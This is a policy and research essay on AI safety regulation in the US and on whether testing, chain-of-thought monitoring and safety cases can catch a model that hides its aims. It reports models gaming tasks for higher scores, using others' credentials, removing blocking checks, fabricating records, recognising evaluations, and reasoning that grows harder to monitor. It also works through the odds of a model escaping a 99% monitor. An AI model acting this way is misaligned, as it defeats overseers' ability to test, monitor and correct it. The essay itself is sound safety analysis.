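Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Its promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

An outside auditor could still discover something that a company would miss or hide. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. An agreement between six American companies also can't protect the public from a careless developer that didn't sign it.

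China's developers are the most obvious example. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Such talks could lead to an agreement that binds developers in both countries, but so far they haven't required any developer to do anything.

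China also has binding rules. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and, since July 2026, regulate services that imitate human companions. These rules give Chinese officials more control over releases than American officials usually have. But the rules mostly concern the content that systems produce for the public, so a model that produced acceptable answers while concealing other aims could satisfy them.

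### The case against restraint

The Trump administration's main argument against strict rules is that they could slow American developers and let China catch up. This argument is serious even for someone worried about AI takeover, because American rules could increase the danger if they let a less careful developer take the lead. A government that controlled the most powerful AI might also use it against other countries.

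Some Republicans also think companies are better placed than Congress to make AI safe. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium for this reason. David Sacks, who designed much of the administration's policy, told Amodei that frontier developers didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Sacks was right that Anthropic could delay its own training, but this wouldn't stop its rivals, which is why Amodei wants a law.

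Technology companies have a related objection to state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads an industry trade group, argues that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

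The argument that safety rules would lose the lead to China is strongest against rules that take a lot of time, such as a long pause, and much weaker against disclosure rules. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate that a state bill, HB 286, was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's main duties were to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. These duties would cost a large company some money, but they seem unlikely to make it lose its lead over China.

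The administration's policy on chips also weakens its argument against safety rules. If it opposes them because America's lead is small, it could protect that lead by selling China fewer chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. In November, the department also tried to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Amodei argues for both safety rules and fewer chip sales to China, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

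### Attempts to override state laws

States have passed the main American AI safety laws, so the administration and the industry have tried to limit what states can do. They want federal pre-emption, in which a national rule overrides state rules on the same subject.

Congress rejected the most sweeping version. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

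- In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

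None of these is a law passed by Congress, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law alone. But federal pressure may have had an effect. Utah's bill had cleared a House committee without opposition, then failed after the White House sent its letter. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. The legislators may have had other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show the lawsuits caused the change.

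In June 2026, members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed a three-year freeze on some state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

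The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, offered a narrower bargain. It would create federal rules for developers that use more than 10^26 operations, and stop states from adding duties about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of such duties, so the bill's effect would depend on how the federal rules compared with the state laws they displaced. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had recommended a similar bargain in October 2025, arguing that supporters of safety rules were strong enough to refuse a broader one.

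Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, although voters who worry about data centres may be thinking of electricity bills. Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. She also wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

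The next Congress may still struggle to pass a strict law. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Trump could also veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. If everyone votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to make lighter rules more likely. Trahan's disclosure rules are therefore more likely to become law before 2029 than limits on training.

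### The rules that developers ask for

Anthropic now asks for much stricter rules than it did a year and a half ago. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that in June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed moratorium on state laws and called for a national standard requiring companies to disclose their safety policies. A year later, Amodei wrote that measures like transparency laws weren't enough, but had "felt like all that was possible". He proposed that qualified outsiders test models for four dangers, and that an agency be able to block a model that fails. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared this to aircraft inspection.

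His essay of 30 November 2026 went further. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes them, his five principles for a federal law are:

- Risk assessment: companies assess a model before they train it and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents.
- Mandatory testing: government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and a regulator can block a model that is too dangerous.
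- Embedded evaluators: these become compulsory, on the model of supervisors who work inside banks.
- A limit on self-improvement: companies wait before using a much more powerful model to develop its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
- A limit on pace: companies can't train or use models beyond certain capability levels until they have adequate safeguards.

For the last principle, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he preferred capability levels. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. In contrast, California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models.

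These principles would cover the period before release, which the European law may not. They would also bind every developer in the United States.

OpenAI's proposal for agreed capability thresholds, unlike Amodei's principles, gives governments no specific role. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They would limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, but Diario TI reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted it doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the limit.

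Critics have attacked Anthropic's proposals from both sides. In 2025, Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning shaping regulation to serve one's own interests, usually at competitors' expense. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly.

Whether incumbents gain depends on the rule. Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 4% for one with $500 million. A capability limit could also protect a leader that has already passed it from a rival that hasn't. But a waiting period would probably hurt the leader most, because the leader is most likely to have a much more powerful new model. Even a rule that helps incumbents could reduce the risk of AI takeover, so a company's financial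 interest in a proposal is a reason to examine it carefully, but not enough to reject it.

Others think Anthropic asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which leaked in October, gave critics new evidence for this view. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

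The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers, which resemble those in SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. A model that was waiting for a good opportunity to seize control might show no sign of imminent danger, so the government might be unable to act until it was too late. Amodei's November principles would handle this case better because they would require a developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before it continued.

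### Barnett's forecast so far

The United States has not yet adopted a requirement for uncovering deception, though Barnett thought one likely before 2035. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one, and Congress hasn't passed one.

California's SB 53 has two provisions on models that evade human control. A developer's framework must explain how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. But this duty to report doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to provoke it, and the law doesn't require anyone to run such a test or otherwise look for deception, so a model that hid its aims successfully would go unreported.

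The rule closest to Barnett's forecast is the EU's code of practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists loss of control among the main risks, and its guidance to developers includes reducing the chance that a model deceives its testers. Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and they sell many of the same models in the United States, so Americans may benefit from a precaution that their government hasn't required.

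Barnett's forecast could still come true. Amodei's proposal includes mandatory tests for loss of control, which an agency could design to detect deception. Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost six years before Barnett's deadline. A forecaster who accepted Barnett's estimate in 2023 therefore has little reason to lower it much because of Trump's opposition. That opposition matters more to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 or 2028. They can reasonably expect American law in those years to make developers publish their plans and report serious incidents, but they can't reasonably expect it to make developers search for hidden aims.

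## Whether safety research and testing address takeover

American law may not require developers to search for hidden aims in their models soon, but some researchers already do so voluntarily. However large their budget, developers go beyond Cotra's naive safety effort only if their work addresses a model like Alex, which passes every test without sharing its developers' aims.

### How much safety research there is

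Safety research has grown quickly, but it's still a small part of AI research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that the three main machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. From the titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Other counts give different shares, partly because their definitions of safety differ. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. That total includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. A later ETO analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, also used a very broad definition, yet found that safety was a small fraction of AI research in both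 the United States and China. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%.

None of these figures measures how much research addresses AI takeover. ETO's total would count a paper on gender bias the same as one on detecting concealed aims. The counts also miss unpublished work, which may be substantial inside companies. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that OpenAI wasn't a major contributor in Georgetown's data, and that companies would say they build safety into their ordinary work.

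*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. These estimates come from an admittedly incomplete list of safety organisations. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online wiki, reports that 80,000 Hours counts "several thousand" people working on major AI risks when it includes researchers at large AI companies and universities.

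Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work in 2026, a number equal to over a sixth of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 estimate. But outsiders haven't confirmed the company's figure, and some of these employees protect models from theft instead of studying the models' goals.

Spending figures would be even harder to interpret, because the same work can improve both safety and the product. A company could count all or none of its reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research.

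### Practice compared with the naive baseline

Cotra's baseline was already fairly demanding, since Magma could tempt Alex to misbehave and ask it to justify its choices. The table compares that baseline with practice in 2026. The outside evaluators include METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation.

| Practice | What it does | Who uses it | In Cotra's baseline? |
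|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural training | Rewards acceptable answers and actions, and penalises others | All the leading developers | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Puts a model in situations that might make it misbehave | Leading developers and outside testers; OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors | Yes, in a simpler form |
| Inspecting a model's internals | Looks for signs of deception or hidden aims in its computation | Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No |
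| Monitoring written reasoning | Has a second model read the steps that the first one writes as it works | OpenAI and other developers of AI agents | Partly: raters judged written justifications |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Gives researchers a known flaw, so they can check whether their methods find it | Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere | No |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Considers what a model might do inside the company before staff rely on it | Google DeepMind's framework covers internal use; OpenAI has begun with limited, monitored access | Partly: Magma tested Alex's behaviour before putting it to work |
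| Outside evaluators | Let people who don't work for the developer test its models | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Not mentioned |

The leading developers therefore do kinds of safety work that the baseline doesn't include. They inspect models' internals and build deliberately misaligned models to find out why a model behaves well. Neither makes much sense as ordinary product testing, because customers don't pay for it.

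CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes behavioural techniques, which examine what a model does, from internal ones, which examine how it does it. Internal techniques could in principle distinguish an honest model from one like Alex. But finding nothing inside a model is reassuring only if the method would probably have found a hidden aim. Researchers can help check this by testing the method on deliberately misaligned models. If auditors can't find a flaw that their colleagues planted, they shouldn't put much trust in a clean result from a real model. Finding it doesn't show that they would also find a flaw that arose by accident during training, because a planted flaw may be easier to detect.

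Monitoring written reasoning is a stronger check than asking Alex to justify its actions, provided developers don't reward the reasoning for looking good. In Cotra's scenario, raters grade the justification along with the action, so training rewards Alex for writing whatever the raters find convincing.

Checks before internal use matter a lot in Cotra's scenario, because the copies of Alex that take over are doing research for Magma. OpenAI's experience with one internal model suggests that cautious internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and OpenAI had designed it to work by itself for very long periods. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI first gave staff limited access and monitored the model. When it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed,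 it paused access, built new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. The repair partly resembled Magma's loop of retraining and retesting, but OpenAI also improved the safeguards around the model.

The table describes what the most careful developers do, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers gave even those companies no more than a D+ for existential safety.

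### What adversarial testing finds

Models still misbehave often enough for testers to find obvious faults. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models got a good score without really doing the task. Fakti's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for two recent Claude models and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

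These differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce this kind of cheating, and that some have not. They are weaker evidence about the danger of takeover. Cotra expected training to remove the misbehaviour that people can find, so she would predict a low rate, such as 0.8%, for Alex as well as for an honest model.

Results also depend on the kind of test. Google's Gemini 4 models were among the most resistant to instructions that attackers hid in the material the models were processing, and these attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned good safety ratings in normal use, but every model it covered did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards. Defences against such attacks mainly protect people from criminals, and they could work well even on a model that has aims of its own.

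OpenAI now gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for faults in its other models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents caught models using credentials that weren't theirs, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such agents can try far more situations than a human team could. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains that what they find depends on their access and resources, and doesn't show how often a fault occurs in real use.

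### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are less informative if a model can tell them apart from ordinary work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic treats it as a weakness in the evidence about its own models in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns that a model could deliberately underperform in a test or exploit gaps in monitoring.

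In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, measured how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts split evenly between the two. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of AI agents at work, it scored 0.95 and people scored 0.996. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests, so a model labelling something a test doesn't prove that it detected signs of one.

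Evaluation awareness may also increase during a model's development. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. One run can't show how common such increases are, but it suggests developers should measure awareness repeatedly instead of only before release. By September 2026, testers had found that GPT-6 Astra recognised their tests around half the time.

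In December, OpenAI acknowledged that each generation of its models had been better at detecting tests than the last. More capable models more easily notice small inconsistencies, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can detect even simulations built from real conversations.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae reports that all six models did worse in the test than in the real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

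The models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, but the rate depended on what a model inferred about the test's purpose. It was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the researchers wanted it to respect warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that they were checking whether it could resist malicious instructions, perhaps because it treated the warnings as an attack.

These tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is some comfort to people who fear that every good test result is faked. But the finding also fits Cotra's view that a capable model will try to work out what its raters want. If a model changes its behaviour based on what it guesses about a test, the result is poor evidence of what it would do outside the test, whether the guess raises or lowers its score. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and ignoring a warning while coding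 is very different from seizing control.

Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic computer systems behind them. It doesn't expect this to be enough, so it also plans to rely on arguments for safety that don't all depend on the same tests. Researchers can simulate an ordinary day's coding quite faithfully, but an opportunity to seize control is both the most important situation to test and the hardest to simulate, because a model smart enough to seize control might see that the opportunity was fake.

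### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and look for a plan to misbehave. This might catch a model that intends harm before it has done anything wrong, which behavioural tests can't do.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods. They called it promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. They wanted developers to consider how training decisions affect it, because a method that makes a model more capable could also make its reasoning less useful to a monitor.

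Early evidence was fairly reassuring. An OpenAI-led study used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether 13 models could control how they wrote their reasoning, for example by solving a problem without using certain words in it. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models that could rarely control their reasoning when asked probably couldn't hide a plan in it very well either. However, the study didn't measure whether the reasoning fully explained what the models did, and all of the models were older and less capable than GPT-6 Astra.

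OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and AISI found a similar trend in its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) tracked several properties that help people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. It reported that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted in May that these properties would weaken unless developers intervened.

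Oversight matters more as developers give agents more freedom. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers can't yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended, and that one misbehaved during AISI's testing. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. Infobae, citing The Decoder, reports that AISI has also warned British legislators that the ability to supervise AI is advancing much too slowly compared with the models.

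This trend affects a forecast differently from evidence about effort. OpenAI is doing more than Cotra's baseline assumes, because it monitors its models' reasoning and the baseline didn't include such monitoring in its present form. But if the reasoning becomes uninformative, the monitoring will give little protection against takeover even if OpenAI continues it. A developer could prevent this by rejecting training methods that make a model harder to monitor, as Anthropic says it will consider doing. If such a method would also make the next model more capable, rejecting it would be a sacrifice, and good evidence of how much the developer values oversight.

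### Whether AI can do the safety research

If there are too few human safety researchers, AI systems might do some of the work, as Shah expects. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, which suggests that a company could use computing power for safety research without first hiring hundreds of people.

However, the work is easiest to automate when someone can measure success. If a model flatters its users, for example, an automated researcher can try many fixes and keep whichever reduces the flattery most, as in Magma's loop but much faster. If a model conceals its aims, a fix that removes those aims could score the same as one that helps the model hide them better, so a faster search might find the wrong fix sooner. Automated researchers would help more with this problem if they found better ways to inspect a model's internals, and people then checked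 those methods on deliberately misaligned models.

People also have to trust the AI that does the research. A developer could use an older model that it understands better, or have different models check one another's work. These precautions are weaker if all the models share a fault that nobody has found.

### Safety cases

Tests and monitoring produce separate pieces of evidence, and someone has to decide whether together they justify using a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a lack of evidence that the system is dangerous isn't enough.

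A company that wanted to use a powerful model for its own research might have to defend the claim that the model won't seize control. It could support this in several ways:

- Inability: the model isn't capable of taking over, as tests of its capabilities show.
- Control: the company's monitoring and security would stop the model if it tried.
- Alignment: the model wouldn't try, because it doesn't have aims that would lead it to.

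The argument from inability gets weaker as models become more capable, so a company would have to rely more on control or alignment. Control depends partly on monitoring, which AISI finds is weakening, and alignment depends partly on tests that models increasingly recognise. A safety case would make the company state which argument it is relying on and let critics attack the weakest part, although it wouldn't fix these problems.

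Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks, and AISI researchers have sketched examples of the arguments from inability and control. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think most of this work uses the name "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of how engineers design them, not just because they pass tests.

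They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic document that justifies a decision somebody has already made. Greenblatt has a related objection: he thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. This worry is reasonable when a company writes a case for its own product while a competitor is close behind. An independent reviewer who could reject the case would reduce the danger.

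The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something close to this in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which called for a law on AI safety and security. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee listed the absence of compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessments among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator with the power to demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block releases. The rules would apply while a company is still developing a system, so they could cover the internal research that worries Cotra. Their effectiveness would still depend on the evidence that companies and reviewers can produce.

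### From detection to prevention

For now, developers mostly rate the risks of their own models, and they told the committee that they would not release unsafe ones. Outside evaluators can challenge these ratings but are not guaranteed access. METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and concluded that conventional tests were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. By December 2026, OpenAI allowed embedded evaluators in at least some form, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

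Experts outside the companies are not confident that the methods will keep working. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. AISI wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", in a letter that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited in November. AISI also said it was highly uncertain whether AI would outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

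Critics add that detecting a misaligned model doesn't prevent a takeover. A monitor can block a harmful action if it reacts in time, but the model may still have the aim that led to the action. The developer's response can matter as much as the quality of the monitor.

For example, suppose a monitor catches 99% of a model's attempts to escape its developer's control, and each attempt is independent. If the developer blocks each attempt and keeps using the model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer permanently stops using the model the first time the monitor catches it, the model can escape only if its first attempt succeeds, which has a 1% chance. If the developer penalises the model and keeps using it, as Magma would, the model might give up or might wait for an attempt the monitor would miss, and then the 99% figure would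 no longer apply.

The developer loses the most by choosing the safest of these responses, because it gives up a model that customers or its own researchers want to use. It may also have to explain why the next model, trained in much the same way, would be different. Better detection therefore reduces the danger of takeover most at a company that is willing to give up a valuable model when it finds something wrong. OpenAI did this, at least for a time, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model's misbehaviour was already visible.

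## How to choose a baseline for a forecast

Forecasters can't know in advance whether a developer will give up a valuable model when its monitors find something wrong. But they don't have to settle on one answer. They can describe several levels of safety effort, then estimate how likely each level is and how likely an AI takeover would be at that level. The overall risk is the weighted average:

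*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *R* is the overall probability of takeover, each *p* is the chance of one level of effort, and each *r* is the risk of takeover at that level. The levels can't overlap, and their chances must add up to 100%.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns show what happens if a hurried race makes developers less careful.

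| Effort | Risk at this level | Chance of this level | Contribution to overall risk | Chance in a hurried race | Contribution in a hurried race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 60% | 20% | 12 points | 50% | 30 points |
| Moderate | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points | 40% | 10 points |
| Strong | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points | 10% | 0.5 points |
| Total | | 100% | 26% | 100% | 40.5% |

A forecaster who assumed minimal effort would put the risk at 60% in both cases, which is more than twice the first total and about one and a half times the second.

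Minimal effort is only 20% likely in the first case, but it accounts for nearly half of the risk. A minimal-safety baseline can therefore be worth studying even for someone who thinks developers will probably do more.

The hurried race example changes only how likely each level is. A real race would probably also increase the risk at each level, because developers would have less time to make their precautions work. If the three risks rose to 65%, 35% and 10%, the total risk would be 47.5%.

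A forecaster who has estimated only the worst case can also use the formula to bound the overall risk. If minimal effort has a 20% chance of happening and would carry a 60% risk, the overall risk is at least 12%, even if every other level of effort carries no risk. It can't be more than 60% unless some other level is more dangerous than minimal effort.

### When one careless developer is enough

The example treats effort as a single level for the whole industry. If one careless developer could cause a takeover, the forecaster also needs to know how likely it is that at least one developer is careless.

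Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of making only a minimal effort. The chance that all five do more is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one makes only a minimal effort is about 67%.

The five developers' choices are probably not independent, because developers respond to the same incidents and laws and copy one another's policies. If all five always behaved alike, the chance of at least one careless developer would be only 20%. But one company's care can also make another less careful. For example, if careful companies attract the most worried researchers, their rivals may be left with the least worried. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five would always be careless. Each developer's chance of being careless would still be 20%, but the chance of at least one careless developer would be 100%.

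A careless developer also decides the outcome only if it can build a system that could take over and that nobody else could stop in time. This is most likely when several developers have similar capabilities and those capabilities are advancing quickly.

A forecaster therefore shouldn't use 67% as the chance of minimal effort without also estimating how often carelessness would decide the outcome. If it did so in a quarter of the cases where it occurred, minimal effort would decide the outcome about 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, the risk would depend on how careful the other developers were.

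### Forecasts that state their assumptions

Greenblatt tried to separate levels of effort in his plans of October 2025. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which has almost no dedicated effort. With those figures, each ten percentage points of probability that a forecaster moves from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 6.8 points.

Greenblatt later helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

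Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, wrote a supplement comparing this recommendation with other plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover, which the table converts into risks of takeover. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors assigned to each plan happening. The plan letters don't match Greenblatt's earlier ones.

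| Plan | What happens | Risk of takeover | Chance of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and make AI research public | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses its longer lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The United States gains time through domestic regulation and measures such as export controls | 55% | 8–25% |
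| C | The leading developer uses some of its lead for safety, without domestic regulation | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Developers race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Taking the middle of each range gives the five plans a combined chance of 89.5%. If one of them happens, the average risk is about 61%, compared with 75% if we assume Plan D. The remaining 10.5% covers other outcomes, including an indefinite halt to frontier development. Depending on how dangerous those outcomes are, the overall risk would be between 54% and 65%.

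This only roughly illustrates how to combine the estimates. The formula needs averages, but the middle of a range isn't necessarily the authors' average, and Lifland's figures are medians across different ways of carrying out each plan. He also wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. The authors all worked on a scenario about the dangers of racing, so they aren't a representative sample of forecasters.

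The plans differ largely in how much time they allow. Lifland estimated that getting from an AI that can automate coding to one capable of taking over would take about six years under Plan A and about one year under Plan D. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it creates.

Plan A also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. If 20 developers each had an independent 20% chance of making a minimal effort, the chance that at least one did would be about 99%. Plan A calls for making nearly all AI research public, partly so that outsiders can notice dangerous practices. If that failed, spreading the technology could make the least careful developer a bigger problem.

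People who agree about the level of effort can still disagree about the risk. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Lifland gives a 28% risk of takeover, and Greenblatt gives 7% for his own Plan A. The outcomes and plans aren't identical, but the gap suggests that stating an assumption about effort removes only part of the disagreement.

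Kokotajlo also thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. That forecast is conditional on those conditions, but his overall forecast is similarly pessimistic because he thinks developers probably won't solve the problem in time. The two estimates will be close for anyone who considers a race very likely.

The plans' chances of being adopted can change faster than the risks. Lawfare reported that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. The estimates in the table also predate Anthropic's November delay and the congressional elections. Either event could lead a forecaster to expect more regulation or caution, even with no new evidence about how hard alignment is.

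### How much difference effort makes

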